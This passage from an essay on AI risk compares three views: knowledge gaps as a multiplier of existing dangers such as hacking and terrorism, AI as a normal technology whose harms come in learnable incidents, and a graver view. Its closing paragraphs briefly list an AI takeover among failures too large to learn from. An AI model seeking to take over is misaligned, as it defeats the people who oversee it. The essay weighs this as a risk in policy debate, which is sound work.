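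The gaps could also act as a multiplier, making other dangers worse. This view fits the arithmetic and most of the cases. Hacking was already dangerous before Mythos Preview, but misjudging a jump in skill leaves defenders less time. Similarly, a private copy of an open-weight model hides terrorists who were already a threat. The view also explains why the gaps matter more for cyberattacks, where warning helps a lot, than for biological attacks, where laboratory work remains the main obstacle. However, "multiplier" can sound more exact than it is. In the invented example, ignorance accounts for three quarters of the risk, but equally defensible numbers would put its share at a tenth or nearly all.

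The remaining possibility is that this is the usual difficulty of managing a new technology. Engineers flew aircraft before they understood metal fatigue, and doctors prescribed drugs whose side effects appeared only after millions of people had taken them. In both industries, people investigated accidents, shared what they learned and made the next version safer. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stress that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable, so this view leaves room for serious harm. But it requires the harm to come in incidents small enough to learn from. The Hugging Face break-in and the false tip in Philadelphia were small enough, but an engineered pandemic or a takeover would not be.

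Of the three views, the multiplier view relies on the fewest untestable assumptions. It doesn't require superintelligence, as the gravest view largely does, or a guarantee that a smaller warning will precede every disaster. Its supporters and those of the "ordinary problem" view would do many of the same things now, such as reporting incidents, repairing old equipment and letting outsiders examine the strongest models. They would disagree about what to do with a model that its developer could neither understand nor show to be safe. Someone who expects to learn from small failures would probably release it to a few customers and watch closely, while someone who fears that the first failure could be the large one would withhold it.
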